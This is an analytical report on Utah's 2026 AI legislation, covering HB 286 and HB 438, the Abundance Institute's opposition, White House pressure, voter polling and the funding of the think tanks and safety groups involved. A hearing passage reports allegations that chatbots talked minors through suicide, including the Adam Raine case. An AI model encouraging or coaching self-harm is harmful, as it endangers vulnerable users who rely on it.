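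May Kennedy, the institute's chief of staff, testified against HB 286 on January 27, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). She said that protecting children was a priority for everybody but that the bill's vague definitions would make it ineffective. Her main example was "severe emotional distress". KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* reported that Kennedy, who comes from a family of eight children, said that children are not good at regulating their emotions and that it made little sense to let AI companies decide what the phrase meant.

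The bill never defines the phrase, and Paul Cutler, a Republican who voted for it, also wanted clearer definitions. But courts already deal with similar language in lawsuits over the infliction of emotional distress, and legislators could have fixed the problem with an amendment. At the same hearing, TechNet made nearly the opposite complaint from Kennedy's, calling the bill "overly prescriptive". Tighter definitions would have satisfied Kennedy but made the bill more prescriptive.

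The committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0, with two members missing the vote.

### Acting before "the next tragedy"

Fiefia told the Deseret News that he had met several parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots, and one parent whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. "We cannot wait for the next tragedy to act," he said, calling delay "negligence". At the committee hearing, he described Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. Raine's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped coach their son.

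Fiefia said that OpenAI had rushed out the model Raine was using to beat a competitor. His answer to the market argument is that competition rewards speed, so safety checks become an afterthought. That is a reasonable reply, but one disputed case can't settle which effect of competition is stronger, and nobody can know whether a published plan would have saved Raine. Most AI companies had voluntarily committed to writing safety plans, and HB 286 had the narrower aim of making it illegal for the largest ones to ignore theirs.

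The institute's staff criticized Fiefia's bills directly, while Fiefia criticized AI companies and Congress. He does not appear to have answered Frazier or Kennedy by name.

Two AI safety groups gave Fiefia substantial help. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, presented the bill to the committee with Fiefia and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The project promotes laws against severe harm from advanced AI. Adam Billen of Encode argued in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* that social media had shown that families can't rely on technology companies to protect them voluntarily. Neither group mentioned the institute in its statement for the bill's launch.

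Not all free-market groups sided with the Abundance Institute. Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, praised the bill's "restrained, transparency-first approach" in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*.

### What Utah voters wanted

Public Opinion Strategies surveyed Utah voters in January 2026 for two of the bill's supporters, the Secure AI Project and Encode. More than 90% supported every component of HB 286, about 80% of them strongly, the Deseret News reported. The pollster also found that 71% worried more about Utah regulating AI too little than too much, and that 61% opposed President Trump's order against state AI laws. Wisor told the Washington Examiner that support was 91% among both Republicans and Democrats.

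Neither the Deseret News article nor the sponsors' press release gives the sample size or the full questions. The press release describes one question, on which 90% of voters supported requiring developers to "implement safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children". The description mentions no costs, and it combines child safety with catastrophic risk, so the result can't show how many people would support a plan for catastrophic risk alone.

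The sponsors also had a stake in the result. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 shortly before he introduced the bill and later used the poll in mass text messages supporting the bill, according to the Washington Examiner. The poll is still decent evidence that the idea, described favorably, was popular in both parties. It can't show how voters would have responded to Frazier's objections, or whether they cared enough to change their vote.

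A 2024 California poll gives a rough idea of what happens when opponents help write the questions. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported on a survey about a state AI safety bill, worded jointly by a group that supported the bill and an economist who opposed it. Just over 60% of voters backed the bill. The state and the bill were different, so the gap between that figure and the 90% in the Utah poll does not measure the Utah poll's bias. But it suggests that a majority can still support a bill when the wording is fairer, though by a much smaller margin.

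Two other Utah surveys had similar results. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), from a group that favors AI regulation, found that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. It surveyed just over 500 Utah voters.

Monson (2026), in *Utah & AI*, reported a larger survey of 1,147 voters for the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Between 73% and 87% wanted some regulation of AI in each area except family life, where the question may have confused people. But voters gave parents the most responsibility for keeping children safe with AI, followed by technology companies and schools, and gave government the least.

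Monson concludes that the law should set general guidelines and leave parents in charge, which is close to Frazier's view. The survey conflicts with HB 286 less than this conclusion suggests, because the bill imposed duties on technology companies and took no decisions away from parents. Parents in the survey were also more likely than the average voter to hold technology companies responsible for keeping harmful AI content away from children.

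### The White House memo

The state Senate's Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, had doubts about HB 286 before the White House publicly intervened. He told the Deseret News in January that Utah should take a "super light touch" with AI development. He worried that the bill would influence how companies built future models and that it might conflict with the intent of Trump's executive order. Cullimore did not rule the bill out but said it needed work.

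On February 12 the White House sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo from its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the administration is "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that goes against its AI agenda. It gives no legal argument and suggests no changes. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop*, White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and nothing he could do would satisfy them. Fiefia responded that he still hoped to "find common ground".

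Days after the memo, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that it never received a final vote. Schultz, who had signed the 2025 letter defending state sovereignty, said he understood the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's text gives those concerns little support, since it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact information to protect national security.

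ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, asked state leaders to revive the bill. The group called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objections. The session ended on March 6 without a vote.

The documented pressure on HB 286 came from the White House. The institute argued against the bill in a newspaper and at a hearing, but the committee that heard Kennedy then approved it with no votes against. Cullimore's preference for light regulation resembles the institute's, but there is no evidence that he got it from the institute or that its staff asked the White House to intervene.

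### The chatbot bill

HB 438, Fiefia's other bill, did much better at first. It covered companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or romance. Besides its limits on content, the bill would have required the chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and to offer crisis resources to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Cullimore regarded it as consumer protection and became its Senate sponsor.

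A House committee approved HB 438 by 8 votes to 1 on the day of the White House memo, according to the Utah Legislature (2026), and the full House passed it 68–1. A Senate committee approved it 5–1 on March 2. The Utah Legislature's minutes list no speaker from the institute at either committee hearing, so Frazier's January interview is the only clear sign of its opposition.

The full Senate then rejected the bill 15 to 12 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438*. The defeat is some evidence against the idea that Utah's Republicans would accept rules on chatbots as long as the state left model development alone. Fiefia said he would keep working with industry on HB 286 between sessions, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

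## Who pays for the institute, and does it affect its arguments?

The dispute over state AI laws is partly about money. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organizations, calls the Abundance Institute "Koch-backed", after Charles Koch, the oil and gas billionaire who funds many free-market groups. The institute has close ties to Koch's philanthropic network, including a board member who runs one of the network's main grantmakers. But LittleSis gives no amount or year for the backing, and even a large grant would not prove that the institute is wrong about AI.

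### The institute's finances

The institute took in $7,096,663 in 2024 and had assets of $1,532,853, according to Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, an online directory. The directory has only one filing for the institute, which was founded in 2024. It lists the institute in North Logan, near Utah State University, rather than in Salt Lake City.

The Abundance Institute raised about $7 million, which is a lot for a new group with about a dozen staff. Its donation page credits its work to the support of "optimistic people like you", but a few large donors probably supplied most of the money. It would take about 71,000 gifts of $100 to raise that much.

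The Abundance Institute doesn't have to name its donors publicly. American charities file tax returns that anyone can read, but the public copies can leave out donors' names. A 2024 copy of the institute's website lists staff and fellows but no donors. Some think tanks disclose more. Consumer Watchdog reported that the Breakthrough Institute, which works on energy and the environment, names Stand Together Trust, a grantmaker that Koch founded, among its funders.

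Donors' tax returns can also show who funds the institute. A charity that makes grants generally has to list the organizations that received more than $5,000. Consumer Watchdog used tax filings to report that Stand Together Trust gave the Breakthrough Institute $250,000 in 2024, and any sizable grant to the Abundance Institute should appear in the same returns.

ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* summarizes those returns but gives only totals. The trust spent $158.7 million in 2024, so it could have covered the institute's entire revenue with less than 5% of its spending, but this doesn't show that it gave the institute any money. The full returns of the trust and the Charles Koch Foundation could probably settle whether "Koch-backed" is literally true, but LittleSis gives no figure from either.

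Technology companies have a more direct interest in blocking state AI laws, and some publish lists of the policy groups they support. LittleSis lists none of these companies as a donor to the institute.

### The ties to Charles Koch's network

The closest tie is Derek Johnson, the executive director of Stand Together Trust. He joined the institute's board in April 2024 and the Charles Koch Foundation's board that November, according to *Derek Johnson*, his directory profile on The Org.

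Stand Together Trust is part of Charles Koch's network. It used to be the Charles Koch Institute, according to a Center for Democracy and Technology event page. Koch was one of its directors until at least 2021, and his son Chase was still a director in 2024, according to ProPublica.

Johnson's board seat matters more than anyone's former job because a nonprofit's board normally hires the chief executive and approves the budget. Grantmakers also often sit on the boards of groups they fund, so the seat makes a grant from the trust more likely. This evidence alone would make it fair to call the institute "Koch-connected."

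LittleSis also lists an earlier post at Stand Together Trust for Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy. Chilson's biographies broadly confirm this. International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* says Chilson worked on "reducing barriers to innovation" at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute. Stand Together's *Neil Chilson* says Chilson led technology policy "and related grant-making" there. Chilson, who now makes the institute's case on AI, therefore used to help run the network's funding for technology policy.

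Chilson then moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, according to the witness biography *About Neil* (2025). Christopher Koopman was the center's executive director before he became the institute's chief executive, according to the center's *Christopher Koopman*. The Charles Koch Foundation has supported the center, and Johnson has chaired its board, according to the center's *Derek Johnson*. Johnson has therefore helped to govern both the center and the institute.

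### Criticism of other groups' donors

Much of the reporting on "abundance" money concerns the wider movement. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies corporate influence on government, published a report on the movement's funders in September 2025. In the announcement, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), the group's director, Jeff Hauser, accused wealthy people with an interest in deregulation of tying a "stale political agenda" to a fashionable idea. Henry Burke, a researcher there, said most supporters were happy to appear alongside organizations that took money from "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters".

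The announcement does not name the Abundance Institute, so Burke's charge applies to it only if it counts as part of the movement. Hauser's charge fits it badly in any case. The institute was filing comments under its own name in March 2024, a year before Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book came out, so it can't have chosen the name to benefit from the book's success.

Confusing the institute with the abundance movement also leads to mistaken conclusions about who funds it. In late 2025, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project reported on leaked fundraising memos from the Abundance Network, an organization separate from the institute. One memo put the movement's funding at $260 million a year: $120 million from the former hedge fund manager John Arnold, $100 million from Steve Ballmer, formerly of Microsoft, and $40 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Gyauch-Lewis,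 2025, *New documents detail nine-figure Silicon Valley–funded abundance movement*).

Moskovitz's philanthropy is also a major funder of AI safety work. Anyone who mistook the memo for a list of the institute's donors would conclude that the institute gets money from one of its opponents' main backers.

DeSmog, a news site that covers the fossil fuel industry's political influence, has criticized the Koch network's role in AI policy. It reported that Americans for Prosperity, a Koch-backed political group, helped influence the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to a DeSmog newsletter archived by Political Emails. The article does not name the institute. There is some overlap between the two groups' work, because Chilson and Josh Smith commented on the same plan in a March 2025 filing, and Chilson signed Americans for Prosperity's letter on preemption the following January. But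 two groups that agree on a policy may sign the same letter whether or not they share a donor.

### What donors could gain

People who bring up a think tank's donors may mean that the donors would benefit from its policies, that they shaped its views, or that its policies are bad. There is reasonable evidence that Koch would benefit from faster growth in AI. Koch Industries is one of the largest privately held fossil fuel companies in the country, and data centers use a lot of electricity. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the AI Action Plan, said that building data centers would probably increase the use of natural gas, according to *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, a DeSmog article reposted by e-mc2.gr.

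That interest does not explain the institute's position on state AI laws well. Requiring a developer to publish a safety plan would hardly reduce its demand for gas. A county could reduce that demand by banning new data centers, but the White House framework that Chilson defended in 2026 would leave zoning to states. Koch's business interests are probably more relevant to the institute's energy work. Koch has funded arguments for smaller government for decades, on many subjects unrelated to gas, so shared ideology seems a better explanation for any support.

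### Whether donors shaped the institute's position

To show that donors shaped the institute's views, critics would need evidence such as a grant agreement requiring a particular position, internal emails about what to publish, or a change of view soon after a gift. LittleSis lists only career histories, and these suggest that the views came before the institute, so donors who liked them had no need to change them. Koopman directed a technology policy program at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, before moving to Utah. Chilson had also worked on pro-innovation regulatory policy well before the institute existed.

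Still, they did much of their earlier work at organizations that received Koch money. Mercatus has received millions of dollars from one of Koch's foundations, according to DeSmog's article. Donors can affect public debate without telling an author what to write, because they help decide which opinions people can make a living arguing for. Koopman and Chilson may believe everything they write, and Congress may still hear from them more often because a rich donor agrees with them. This is a fair concern about the institute, but it applies to most think tanks, including those that promote AI safety.

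### Whether the position is wrong

To show that the institute is wrong, critics would need evidence about what the laws cost companies, how often they conflict, and whether they prevent harm. The institute's funding does not make Chilson's argument that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms any stronger or weaker.

Donors matter more when readers have to rely on an author's judgment. A think tank chooses which state bills to use as examples and which studies to leave out, and few legislators have time to check. Knowing who funds it would give them a reason to examine those choices more closely.

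The institute does not appear to have responded publicly to the "Koch-backed" label. In Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025), Koopman said the institute wants to help those "who will have the next breakthrough idea", but they are unlikely to be the people funding the $7 million organization.

A list of major donors would answer the question much better. The institute also has little basis for objecting to such a list, since Taylor Barkley and his co-authors, in their primer on technopanic, listed the funders behind two open letters on AI risk.

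### The money behind Utah's transparency bill

The Washington Examiner made a similar charge against Encode and the Secure AI Project, the two safety groups that promoted Doug Fiefia's HB 286. It said both had considerable links to progressive politics and were "quietly stoking the flames" of a Republican dispute.

The Examiner documented Encode's donors fairly well. Sneha Revanur, who founded the group in 2020, said in 2023 that its main source of funding was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which two major Democratic donors run. The Examiner also counted staff members' former jobs with Democratic politicians and the pronouns on their LinkedIn pages as signs of the group's politics, though the pronouns are not evidence of who funded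 the bill.

There is less evidence about the Secure AI Project's funding. Nick Beckstead, its chief executive, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main philanthropic organization, now called Coefficient Giving. Howie Lempel, whom the Examiner identified as policy director, spent about a year there as a senior adviser. But the Examiner gave no grant amount, so its case resembles LittleSis's case against the Abundance Institute. If anything, the institute's tie to Koch is closer, because Johnson runs a Koch grantmaker while sitting on the institute's board, whereas Beckstead and Lempel no longer work for Moskovitz's organization.

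Both groups answered the Examiner by stressing that they work with both parties. Adam Billen of Encode called his group a "nonpartisan nonprofit" and pointed out that it had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration to pass the Take It Down Act. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said it supported both Republican and Democratic legislators. These are decent replies to the charge of partisanship, but neither explains what role donors play in setting the groups' priorities.

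The Examiner objected that the donors were on the left and were trying to influence a Republican state. It didn't identify any way they would profit from HB 286. It quoted Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, who wrote in 2021 that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with a conservative organization taking liberal money. Watson thought skepticism was warranted when such groups moved left as the money arrived. That is a sensible test of influence, but the Examiner didn't show that Encode or the Secure AI Project had changed position after receiving a grant, and neither group presents itself as conservative.

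The safety groups spent money on Utah politics more directly than the institute is known to have. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for it, and its co-founder and a policy analyst also registered as lobbyists. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign, which the institute could not legally have done because federal tax law bars charities of its type from contributing to campaigns.

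The donation is a good reason to ask whether Encode influenced Fiefia, but he had publicly opposed the federal moratorium seven months earlier, so the money can't explain why he wanted states to regulate AI. Encode may have had more influence on the details of the bill. Billen said it had worked with Utah policymakers to "help craft smart policy", and a legislator with a small staff might find such help more useful than a donation. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner's request for comment.
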